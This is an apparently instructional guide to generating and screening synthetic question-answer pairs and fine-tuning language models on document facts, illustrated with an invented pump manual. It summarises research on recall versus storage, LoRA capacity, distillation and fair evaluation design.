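How to combine several judges' verdicts depends on whether it is worse to keep a bad pair or to drop a good one. *Beyond Consensus* found that letting a minority of judges veto an output worked better than majority voting. *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) used two judges from different developers. It dropped questions that failed any of three basic tests, one of them for factual correctness, and then required an average score of at least 8 out of 12. A veto makes sense for a pump manual, because if it drops a good question about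 the seal, the generator can always write another.

### Rules for numbers and names

Ordinary software can check some things more reliably than a judge. It can check that each number in the answer appears in the passage and that the question names the pump. For the Tarn P4, these checks would reject answers containing 1,080 hours or 200 °C, because those figures aren't in the passage, and the question "What material is the seal?", because it doesn't name the pump. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a case where the number check would have helped. A model's response added that an event had killed 224 people, and the judge missed that this figure was absent from the source.

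But a program that looks only for digits would accept an incorrect maximum inlet pressure of 4 bar, because the page contains a "4" in "P4". Matching each number together with its unit avoids this. The program would also reject the correct answer of 300 hours in the previous section's seal-change calculation, because 300 isn't on the page. Pairs like that need a rule that repeats the subtraction.

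Reading a sample of errors can show which rule to write. For *X-Coder* (2026), people examined 150 generated programming tasks and found wrong expected test results in 12.7% of them. Tests with no expected output accounted for 94% of the wrong results, and the researchers then added a simple filter for such tests.

Checks on form alone don't show whether the answers are true. Every conversation in Hosen's dataset passed tests for format and empty fields, and there were no duplicates, but the dataset still contained the false claims about healthcare, scholarships and medical schools.

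### The German-law study

Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, had a model screen a large set of pairs and then trained on the screened set. They started from four German laws (the Civil Code, the Criminal Code, the Social Code and the Basic Law) and stored each section with its number and the name of its law. GPT-4 then wrote questions at four levels of difficulty, with answers that had to cite the relevant section and draw only on it.

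Section 857 of the Civil Code, for instance, states only that possession passes to the heir. A level 1 question asks what happens to possession after a death. In a level 2 question, a client who has inherited from his brother asks whether he must wait for a court before he can access the belongings. A level 3 question describes a tenant who has died and an acquaintance who takes valuables from the flat before the heir arrives, then asks whether the heir already possesses them. Level 4 questions need two or more sections to answer.

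GPT-4 screened the pairs using a second prompt, which contained the section and up to five pairs. It had to answer yes or no for each pair and give a one-sentence reason. It had to reject a pair if the answer used information from outside the section, the question was vague, or the pair nearly duplicated another.

| Level | Pairs written | Pairs kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: what the section says | 12,048 | 9,993 | 83% |
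| 2: a client's question | 12,194 | 8,986 | 74% |
| 3: a scenario | 7,094 | 4,485 | 63% |
| 4: several sections | 441 | 441 | 100% |
| Total | 31,777 | 23,905 | 75% |

Bashir and colleagues take the perfect score at level 4 as a sign that the reviewer mostly removed noise and repetition. It could also mean that the reviewer was poor at judging these answers. The published prompt supplies only one clause, while a level 4 answer draws on several, so a strict reviewer would probably reject some. The study doesn't report an error rate for the pairs that passed review or separate rejections for duplication from rejections for error.

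The researchers fine-tuned two models with LoRA. GPT-4.1 marked the models' answers to open questions about the Civil Code, on which Gemma 3 12B rose from 36.8% to 76.4% and Llama 3.1 8B from 39.2% to 59.2%. Gains on multiple-choice questions about the Code were smaller, at 8.1 points for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama. On open questions about legal documents from the web, with a passage in the prompt, Gemma gained 15.8 points and Llama 12.4.

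They also trained both models on 15,734 pairs from a single, simpler prompt with no screening. Gemma gained 9.8 points on the open Civil Code questions, but Llama lost 1.6 points on those and 7.6 on the open questions about web documents. These results don't show that screening made the difference, because the better set also had four levels of question and about 8,000 more pairs, and nobody trained a model on the graded pairs without the screen. The test questions came from sections of the law outside the training set, so the gains can't be simple recall of the trained facts.

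### How many errors remain

A screen's value depends on how many pairs were wrong to begin with. Suppose a generator writes 20,000 pairs about pumps and 4% of them are wrong. The screen removes 75% of the wrong pairs and 5% of the good ones:

- wrong pairs: 800 before screening, 200 after
- good pairs: 19,200 before screening, 18,240 after

That leaves 18,440 pairs, of which 200, or about 1.1%, are wrong. The general formula is:

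remaining error rate = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − g)]

Here e is the original error rate, c is the share of wrong pairs that the screen removes, and g is the share of good pairs that it removes. If the screen caught only 25% of the wrong pairs, as the judges of student feedback did, 3.2% of the remaining pairs would be wrong. If it caught 75% but 16% of the generated pairs were wrong, 4.8% of the remaining pairs would be wrong. In the original example, only 600 of the 1,560 pairs that the screen rejects are wrong, but a high share of mistaken rejections is normal when errors are rare.

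A second screen with the same catch rate could cut the error rate to 0.3% if its misses were independent of the first screen's. If it missed exactly the same 200 pairs, it would remove nothing but another 912 good pairs, so the error rate would rise slightly.

Engineers can estimate c and g by having people label a sample of pairs and comparing the labels with the screen's decisions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this method for judge models. The sample should include rejected pairs. An expert who rated both kinds for *BioGraphletQA* (2026) scored the accepted pairs well above the rejected ones. Testing a screen on planted errors is quicker but makes it look better than it is. One detector that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained scored 0.996 out of 1 on errors a model had made on request, and about 0.67 on natural ones.

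After screening, an expert should check a random sample of the remaining pairs against their passages. If a share p of the pairs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of n pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. Finding no errors in 300 pairs therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the upper limit when no errors are found is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

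If the expert finds no errors in a sample of 300, up to about 180 of the 18,440 pairs could still be wrong. At the example's 1.1% error rate, the expert would more likely find about three errors, which would put the upper limit at about 2.6%. The calculation also assumes that the expert catches every error, but people miss some, particularly in long documents. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues' trained annotators were individually right about 77% of the time, and right 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If the expert catches only three in four errors, the upper limit after finding none in 300 pairs rises from 1% to about 1.3%.

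### When the source is wrong

Each pair should have a record of the document, edition and sentence it came from. With ten pairs for each fact, one misreading can produce ten false pairs, and an engineer who finds one can use the record to find the other nine. *YourBench* (2025) has the generator attach citations to each pair and uses approximate text matching to check that the cited text appears in the source. The check doesn't prove the cited text supports the answer, and the Vivaldi pair in the previous section would have passed.

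Records matter most when a source changes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from section 574b of the German Civil Code. Before 1 January 2025, tenants had to object to the termination of a lease in writing, with a handwritten signature. Now an email is enough. A pair written from the old text would pass every screen described above. With a record of each pair's source, an engineer can find and review all the pairs from section 574b. Deleting them may be a mistake, because the old rule still applies to objections made before the change. It is better to put the date in the question.

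Medical guidance changes in the same way. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) includes the drop from 18 to 6 in the United States minimum age for taking pitolisant, a narcolepsy drug.

All these screens test whether a pair agrees with its source. Neither they nor a record can show that the source was wrong from the start. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues say explicitly that their own benchmark measures this agreement, not truth. If a misprint in the Tarn P4 manual gave the maximum inlet pressure as 60 bar instead of 6, the judge, the second generator and the number rule would all accept a pair that gave 60 and reject one that gave 6. Finding the misprint would take another source, such as the rating plate on the pump or an engineer who has worked on one.

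## What training on the pairs changes in the model

A model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked. After training on the Tarn P4 manual, a model might complete "Replace the seal every" with "1,800 operating hours" and even reproduce the whole page, yet answer a question about the seal interval with a figure from another pump. Researchers call the ability to reproduce the text storage, memorisation or encoding, and the ability to answer questions from it recall or extraction. A low training loss is evidence of storage but only weak evidence of recall.

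### The invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, separated the two by training small models from scratch, so that they knew everything in each model's training data. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. A program turned these details into a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers trained the models on everyone's biographies, then on question-answer pairs about half of the people. They tested the models with the same six questions about the other half, whose details had appeared only in biographies.

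With one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy, but they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Models with up to 682 million parameters did no better, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies, and neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning solved the problem. After full fine-tuning, the models answered questions about the people in the training pairs almost perfectly, but they couldn't do the same for other people.

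Rewriting the biographies before the first stage of training made an enormous difference:

| Biographies for each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the details always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five in different words, with the details in the same order | 41% |
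| Five in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

Changing the order helped more than changing the words, provided each person had several versions.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models from the start on a mix of everyone's biographies and question-answer pairs about half of the people, with pairs making up four fifths of the entries. With only one biography per person, the models correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, or 77.7% when a language model had written the biographies in a more natural style. The models learned the answers in the pairs first, then the matching biographies, and only later the details of people without pairs. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who starts with past exam papers and looks up the answers in the textbook.

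### Where the probes found the facts

To find out why the rewrites helped, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each token on the way to a prediction. If the probe can predict a person's employer from the hidden state at a certain token, that information is available to the model at that point. The researchers kept the model fixed, apart from a small adjustment to how it represents input tokens.

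One study placed probes just before each of the six details in a biography. In models trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time at earlier positions and almost every time at the token immediately before the employer's name. After training on five shuffled rewrites of each biography, it was right almost every time at the first position, before the model had read any of the details.

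The first kind of model had tied the employer to the text before it, such as the birth date and university, instead of to the person. A question that gives only the name doesn't include that text. Birth dates, the exception, fit this explanation. They came directly after the name in the unshuffled biographies, and the models correctly answered 33% of questions about them, far more than about most other details. In a second test, the probe received only a person's full name, and its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions.

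If every page of a pump manual lists the seal interval, then the pressure, then the material, a model trained on it may learn that "fluorocarbon" follows "6 bar" without connecting it to the Tarn P4 pump. A question-answer pair avoids this by putting the pump's name close to the answer, which is a reason to include the full name in every question.

Rewriting only some of the documents can be enough. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the training data, each with five shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on pairs about these new people. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general English text instead of the extra biographies did not have this effect. For a range of pumps whose manuals share a layout, rewriting some of the manuals might make the others easier to recall. But these models were trained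 only on biographies, whereas a commercial model has already been trained on many other kinds of text.

### Questions before documents

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, tested how the order of training affects Llama 2, an ordinary pretrained model. They used Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, with about five generated pairs per article. The model could train on both the articles and the pairs for 1,720 films. For another 256, it trained only on the articles, and the pairs served as the test.

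Llama 2 did better than the biography models. Its version with 7 billion parameters answered 9.5% of the test questions before training and 27.6% after training on the test articles alone. The original model answered 72.2% when it had the article in its prompt. Training on the articles had brought the model's perplexity on them close to 1, so it had almost memorized them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it equals 1 when the model gives every correct token a probability of 1. Jiang and colleagues call this combination of very low perplexity and poor answers the "perplexity curse".

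Their remedy, pre-instruction-tuning, moves the pairs to the beginning. The model trains on pairs about the 1,720 films, then on those pairs together with their articles, and finally on the 256 test articles. The results for the smaller model were:

| Order of training | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| All the articles, then the training pairs | 30.3% |
| All the articles and the training pairs mixed together | 39.4% |
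| Training pairs with their articles, then the test articles | 45.4% |
| Training pairs, then the pairs with their articles, then the test articles | 48.1% |

The version with 70 billion parameters improved from 46.4% with the usual order to 62.7% with pre-instruction-tuning.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the effect to a difference between pairs and articles. An article packs many facts together, and a sentence such as "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame" doesn't name the film. A model that has already learned from a pair who edited *Oppenheimer* can connect that sentence to a fact it knows how to retrieve. It can then do the same with similar sentences in new articles.

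A further experiment supports this. The researchers showed the model each training film's pairs three times and its article three times. Accuracy on the test films was 38.2% when the pairs came first and 27.2% when the article came first, which was no better than training on the test articles alone. When the model instead cycled through all the material three times, the order within each cycle mattered much less: accuracy was 45.9% with the pairs first and 43.2% with the article first. That makes sense, because pairs that follow an article in the first cycle come before it in the second.

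Training on documents can also make the model forget the pairs. A stage of training on the articles alone reduced its accuracy on the training questions from almost perfect to 30%. The method therefore keeps the pairs in the second stage. It also worked, though less well, when the pairs came from subjects other than film.

An engineer who already has pairs for older pumps could train the model in the same order, first on the old pairs, then on the old pairs with their manuals, and then on the Tarn P4 manual. Jiang and colleagues withheld pairs about the final documents because they needed them for the test. The engineer has no reason to withhold the Tarn P4 pairs and could add them to the last stage.

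### Recall in current models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the largest models now store nearly everything in common reference works and have more difficulty recalling facts than storing them. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight attempts at every question, and collected more than 4 million responses.

The study measured storage by giving the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model then had to finish the sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either task in more than half of its attempts. The study measured recall with four closed-book questions, two in the article's direction and two reversed, and the model had to pass all four.

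GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without thinking (generating intermediate text before the answer), and 11% to 12% with it. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

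The definitions account for some of the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model answered each question correctly 93% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would miss at least one of the four for about a quarter of the facts. The strict test doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts even on questions that ask for the fact in the same direction as the article states it.

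The gap between storing a fact and recalling it is widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the first group and 63.3% from the second. A manual for an uncommon pump is rarer than any of these pages, so a model trained on it once is likely to have trouble recalling what it stored. The single-biography models were an extreme case, since they could complete a biography but not answer questions about it.

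### Thinking before answering

In Calderon and colleagues' tests, thinking let reasoning models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most about a fifth of the facts they hadn't stored. This suggests that thinking mainly helps a model reach what it has stored. The models are unlikely to have worked the answers out from other facts, because the questions needed no chain of deductions.

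Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the mechanism by switching thinking on and off in the same models. They found two effects, one of which comes just from having more tokens to process. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Longer filler helped only up to a point, and performance on the first set declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

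The other effect comes from recalling related facts. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was turned off, but with thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. To isolate this effect, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. These facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length.

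False facts in the reasoning make the final answer less likely to be right. When all the recalled facts were true, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on the first set and 71.1% on the second. When at least one was false, it was right 26.4% and 32.2% of the time. This is partly because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

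For the Tarn P4, this suggests letting the model recall what it knows about the pump before it answers. It also means that a false pair about the seal could lead to a wrong answer about something else. But neither group fine-tuned a model on new facts, so it is uncertain how much recall would help with facts learned from pairs.

Training can also improve recall itself. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that reasoning models don't do their best thinking on factual questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can teach them to recall more. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable.

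Reinforcement learning is poor at adding new facts. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) hid invented codes in a training set. One question, for example, asked for the code of user80400, and the answer was 49. They measured the result in bits, where each bit stored doubles the probability that the model gives to the right code. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning stored none. It can reward only answers that the model produces, and the model never guessed an eight-digit code. Supervised fine-tuning on pairs is therefore the natural way to store the Tarn P4's service interval, and reinforcement learning could follow to improve recall.

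The hidden codes also show how much repetition a fact needs. An eight-digit code contains 26.4 bits. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a code that appeared once in the set, 18.9 bits if it appeared four times and 23.8 bits if it appeared 16 times. The last figure is 2.6 bits short of the full code, so after 48 exposures the model gave the correct code a probability of about 16%. The model was very small, with half a billion parameters, and a service interval is much easier to learn than eight random digits. But for part numbers and similar codes, the results suggest that ten pairs per fact is reasonable, and perhaps a little low.

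### Which tokens count towards the loss

The loss described earlier for pairs covers only the answer's tokens, but an engineer can include the question's tokens too. The choice matters most when answers are short. "What is the maximum inlet pressure of the Tarn P4?" takes perhaps 14 tokens and "6 bar." takes three, so if every token counts equally, the answer contributes less than a fifth of the loss terms. The question's tokens train the model to predict how questions about pumps begin and which pump they mention. This might help it learn an unfamiliar product name, but it doesn't directly teach the pressure.

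Jiang et al. and Tan et al. both computed the loss only on the answers, so their results don't show whether including the questions in the loss would make the model store more or less knowledge. Computing the loss on the answer alone is the safer default for a closed-book model, because the user will always supply the question.

The length of the answer also affects what the model learns. Jiang and colleagues average the loss over the tokens in each answer. The number makes up about half of the answer "6 bar" but one fifteenth of a 15-token sentence, where the model may improve mostly by learning the phrasing.

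He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Select to Know*, correct for this by giving each token a weight:

- weight = 1 if the model's prediction for the token is wrong
- weight = H / log V if the prediction is right

H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible tokens, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. A token that the model predicts correctly and confidently has a weight near 0. In "6 bar", the "6" would have a weight of 1 as long as the model gave another number a higher probability, while the weight of "bar" might soon fall to 0.02.

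On multiple-choice medical questions, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 33.5% before training, 32.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 35.1% with the weighted loss. The weighted loss also beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.3 points in law and 0.5 in finance. These gains are small, and the method also gives heavy weight to the generator's mistakes, because they are among the tokens the model finds least likely. For example, if a pair wrongly gives the seal interval as 1,080 hours, the wrong number gets full weight.

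Jiang and colleagues tried to improve recall from documents by halving the weight, during training, of all document tokens that didn't appear in answers, but found this ineffective.

### Full fine-tuning, LoRA and capacity

Early evidence suggested that LoRA could hardly add facts, but it came from training on general instructions and responses, as in *LIMA*, rather than pairs about particular documents. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that models fine-tuned with LoRA relied almost entirely on what they had learned in pretraining, while full fine-tuning changed their predictions much more.

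Tan and colleagues measured how much information LoRA can store by training on random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Each sequence contained 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. On a tiny model with 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained parameter. LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4, depending mainly on its rank and on which layers it modified. At rank 16, it stored 86% as much per trained parameter as full fine-tuning.

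For a model with 7 billion parameters, a rank-16 adapter on all the main matrices has about 40 million parameters. At a cautious estimate of 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 80 million bits (10 megabytes), enough for about 3 million eight-digit codes at 26.4 bits each. No pump manual contains nearly that much information, so the number of parameters is rarely a reason to choose full fine-tuning for a specialist collection.

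In practice, adapters fail much earlier. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained adapters for two 8-billion-parameter models on fictional names and phone numbers, written as question-answer pairs. At a given rank, accuracy fell as the list grew, and it fell sooner at low ranks. When the list reached 64,000 tokens, a single large adapter could no longer store all of it. An entry takes perhaps 25 tokens, so that is only two or three thousand phone numbers, or about 100,000 bits.

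This is far below what one would expect from the measurements in bits. The two tests differ in several ways, but the most likely reason for the gap is the amount of training. Tan and colleagues trained their tiny model for up to 256,000 steps on the random sequences, and stopping at 16,000 would have lowered their measurements by 14% to 34%. Fine-tuning runs are usually much shorter and are likely to end before the adapter is full. A count of facts also depends on how much storage each fact needs. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) counts each question with its answer as one fact, but a yes-or-no answer needs much less storage than a ten-digit phone number.

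Training time may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about how rank affects storage per parameter. Tan and colleagues found that it rose from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. Back and colleagues tested ranks from 2 to 1,024 and found that low ranks stored the most tokens per parameter. A very large adapter trained on a short schedule leaves much of its capacity unused. In both studies, higher ranks stored more in total.

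An adapter trained on more information than it can store may lose more than the excess. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, an adapter stored 54% of the information in 3,200 random sequences, but with 6,400 sequences the measured amount fell to zero. Their measure ignores sequences that the adapter has learned only slightly, so the adapter may have retained something, but not enough to be useful.

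One alternative is to divide the material among several small adapters. Back and colleagues found that this beat one large adapter with the same total number of parameters, as long as the software always loaded the right one. On questions about research papers, they chose adapters by comparing embeddings, and wrong choices lowered accuracy so much that a single adapter could do better. Pumps might be an easier case, because if a question contains "Tarn P4", a simple rule can load the adapter for that range.

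### Linking the question to its source

*KEFT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a second term to the loss, meant to strengthen the link between a question and the knowledge behind it. For each example, a generator produces a short statement of knowledge, a question and an answer. During training, the original model receives the statement and the question, while the model being trained receives only the question. The software measures the cosine similarity between the two models' hidden states at the end of the question. The similarity is 1 when the states point in the same direction.

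The added term rewards high similarity when the statement belongs to the question and low similarity when it comes from another example. The full loss is:

L = L(answer) + λ L(link)

The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and 1 worked best. In the Tarn P4 example, the aim is for a model that reads only "What material is the Tarn P4's seal?" to reach a state similar to that of a model that has just read the sentence about fluorocarbon.

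Li and colleagues tested the method on three older models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o to compare their answers with those of the same models without this training. On Australian law, the LLaMA model won 87.5% of these comparisons when trained on ordinary pairs and 92.2% when trained with the added term. On Chinese company announcements, the figures were 92.8% and 94.2%. ChatGLM won 89.7% on Australian law with the added term, slightly less than the 91.5% it won with the better of two ordinary losses. Most of the improvement came from the pairs, and the added term usually added a few points.

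In the same study, a higher LoRA rank improved the results when there were few pairs but made them worse when there were many. The researchers attributed the decline to overfitting and to repetitive or incorrect pairs in the larger sets.

### Learning from a copy that can read the passage

Prompt distillation uses a copy of the model with the source passage in its prompt as a teacher. The model in training, the student, sees the same question without the passage. An ordinary pair gives the student one correct token at each position. The teacher gives it a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

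D = Σ p(teacher) log [p(teacher) / p(student)]

The sum covers every possible token at every position in the answer, and D is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

Given the Tarn P4 page and the question about inlet pressure, the teacher might assign "6" a probability of 0.90 and "six" 0.08. Training on an ordinary pair with the answer "6 bar" would push the probability of "six" towards zero, as it would for a wrong answer like "60". Distillation teaches the student that "6" is the usual form and "six" is acceptable. Writing several answers to each question, as PA-RAG does, conveys some of the same information less efficiently.

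Kujanpää and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, point out that self-distillation doesn't need a stronger model as the teacher. The teacher and student also start out identical, a property that researchers use to limit forgetting. The answers are in the model's own style, as in Park and colleagues' self-written pairs, and keeping the passage out of the student's prompt avoids contextual shadowing.

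The student also learns the teacher's uncertainty. Asked what temperature the seal can withstand, a teacher that detects that the page doesn't mention it may spread its probability over several answers or decline to answer, and the student will learn to do the same. The student also learns the teacher's misreadings of the page.

A later method, Deep Context Distillation (2025), also matches the hidden states in every layer. Back and colleagues think it takes a lot of compute for that reason. Even the simpler form requires access to the teacher's probabilities as well as its text, and the teacher must process the passage for every training question. Training on ordinary pairs requires neither, and an engineer can read the pairs before training starts.

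## Setting up a fair test

Suppose a model trained on question-answer pairs from the Tarn P4 manual answers 48% of a tester's questions correctly. (All test results for the pump here are invented.) The model may have learned nearly half of the manual's contents, but it may also have known some answers already, guessed others from what is usual for pumps, or seen the same questions in training. A tester can separate these possibilities, but must do most of the work before training starts.

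### What the model knew already

The tester should first put the questions to the untrained model without supplying any document. One answer per question isn't enough, because small changes to the prompt can change the answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used a more careful method called SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge). They built ten prompts for each question, each with a random set of four solved examples of the same type of question. From each prompt they collected one greedy answer, made by taking the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, made by choosing tokens partly at random, for a total of 170 answers per question.

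| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County |

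About a third of the questions were labelled Unknown to the model, Google's PaLM 2-S. Varying the examples used in labelling made the labels more reliable. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly, but this maximum was higher when the researchers had labelled the questions using fewer than ten sets of examples.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* repeated the procedure in 2026 on newer models, with 20 runs of three random examples each, and kept only the HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. Fewer runs take less compute but miss more facts that the model sometimes gets right. If a model gives the right answer once in a hundred attempts, it has about a 20% chance of never giving it in 160 independent samples and an 82% chance in 20. The model may also have stored an Unknown fact but be unable to recall it,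 as Calderon and colleagues found for many facts from Wikipedia.

SLiCK can also count a fact as known when the model has only guessed it. Fluorocarbon is a common material for seals, so a model asked 170 times about the Tarn P4's seal will probably say "fluorocarbon" at least once. That one answer would make the fact count as known, although the pump doesn't exist. A model is much less likely to guess an answer of 1,800 operating hours.

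Another option is to choose a model whose pretraining data can't contain the facts. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests knowledge injection on a 13-billion-parameter model pretrained only on text from before 1931. Few engineers can choose their model that way, but they can use the check in *LastingBench* (2025), which looks for questions that a model answers correctly without the relevant passage. Such questions can't show what training added, so the tester should replace them or report them separately.

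### Trained facts and withheld facts

A fair test includes questions about two groups of facts. The first group appears in the training pairs, and the questions use new wordings to check whether the model has absorbed the facts. The engineer keeps the second group out of the pairs to measure how much the score rises for other reasons, such as better guessing or a better answer format.

Before fine-tuning, PaLM 2-S never gave the right greedy answer to a WeaklyKnown question. After fine-tuning on different facts, it answered between 6.5% and 17.2% of the WeaklyKnown test questions correctly, depending on the training set and training time. A tester who looked only at trained facts could easily mistake this kind of improvement for new knowledge.

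The model must not be able to infer the withheld facts from the ones it was trained on. Gekhman and colleagues removed every training example that shared a subject or an answer with the test set. For a separate test on new types of question, they also dropped types that were too close to the training questions, such as where someone died when the training set asked where people were born. When the test covers a single manual, every fact is about the same pump, so a shared subject is unavoidable, but obvious clues can still be removed. For example, withholding the seal's material is little use if a training pair explains that the coolant attacks rubber and the manual therefore specifies fluorocarbon. Withholding a whole section, such as the one on wiring, is safer.

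Engineers who want the finished model to cover the wiring section can run the test first and then train again on everything with the same settings. A further set of questions on unrelated facts the model already knew shows whether training has damaged that knowledge.

### Leakage

Leakage means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. In most tests of language models, the answers shouldn't be there either. A test of whether a model has absorbed a fact is different because the model has to train on that fact, so only the wording of the question can be new.

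If one generator writes both the training and test questions from the same prompt, many test questions will be near-copies of training questions. A model can then score well by repeating memorised answers to familiar wording. Software that looks for copies may miss them. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026) checked its generated questions against existing tests by searching for shared sequences of 22 to 30 tokens. That length is reasonable for long exam questions, but "How often does the seal on a Tarn P4 pump need replacing?" has fewer than 20 tokens, so the search would miss even an exact copy. Searching for shorter sequences would catch the copy but not a paraphrase. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) reviews evidence that paraphrased and translated test questions escape the standard checks and still raise scores.

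A generator that writes both the training pairs and the test also puts its mistakes into the test. If it misread the inlet limit as an outlet limit, the training pair and the answer key would both contain the error, and the model would score a point for repeating it.

For these reasons, people, ideally those who use the machine, should write some of the test questions from the manual without seeing the training pairs. A mechanic is more likely to type "P4 seal, 1700 hrs on the clock, due yet?" than the kind of question a generator would produce from a maintenance page.

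A different generator can write the rest, because models may do better on questions in their own wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on about 100 exam questions, both in their original wording and as reworded by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score rose by 8.9 points on the reworded questions, while four of the other five models did worse and the average across all six fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. With so few questions, this could be chance.

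### A ceiling and a control

Some questions are hard even for a model that can read the answer. To measure this, the tester gives the untrained model the source passage along with each question. Its accuracy with the passage is a practical ceiling for the trained model, and reading its wrong answers is a good way to find unclear questions and errors in the answer key.

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

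gain = (after − before) / (ceiling − before)

If a model scores 8% before training, 48% after it and 97% with the page in its prompt (its ceiling), the gain is (48 − 8) / (97 − 8), or 0.45 of the possible improvement. In Jiang and colleagues' test on films, the smaller model finished at 48.1%, but it started at 9.5% and had a ceiling of only 72.2%. Its gain was therefore 0.62, much higher than in the first example despite the similar final score.

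Any report should include the three scores alongside the gain. When the model already scores 90% and the ceiling is 97%, two or three lucky answers can change the gain substantially. The gain can also exceed 1, because a model may misread a long passage whose content it would have learned correctly from short pairs.

The other useful reference point is a control model, trained with the same settings on the same number of pairs from unrelated documents. It learns to reply briefly, with a figure and a unit, but it learns nothing about the Tarn P4. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* includes a similar control, a model trained only on facts it already knew. The results for the pump might look like this:

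| Model | Trained facts (126 questions) | Withheld facts (60 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8% | 8% |
| Trained on unrelated manuals | 12% | 12% |
| Trained on the Tarn P4 pairs | 48% | 13% |
| Untrained, with the page in its prompt | 97% | 97% |

Here format accounts for about 4 of the 40 points gained on trained facts. Measuring from the control's 12% lowers the gain from 0.45 to 0.42. On withheld facts the trained model does no better than the control, as expected. If it had scored 30% on them, that would suggest it had worked out or guessed some answers from the trained facts, and part of its 48% on the trained facts might have come about the same way.

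### Marking the answers

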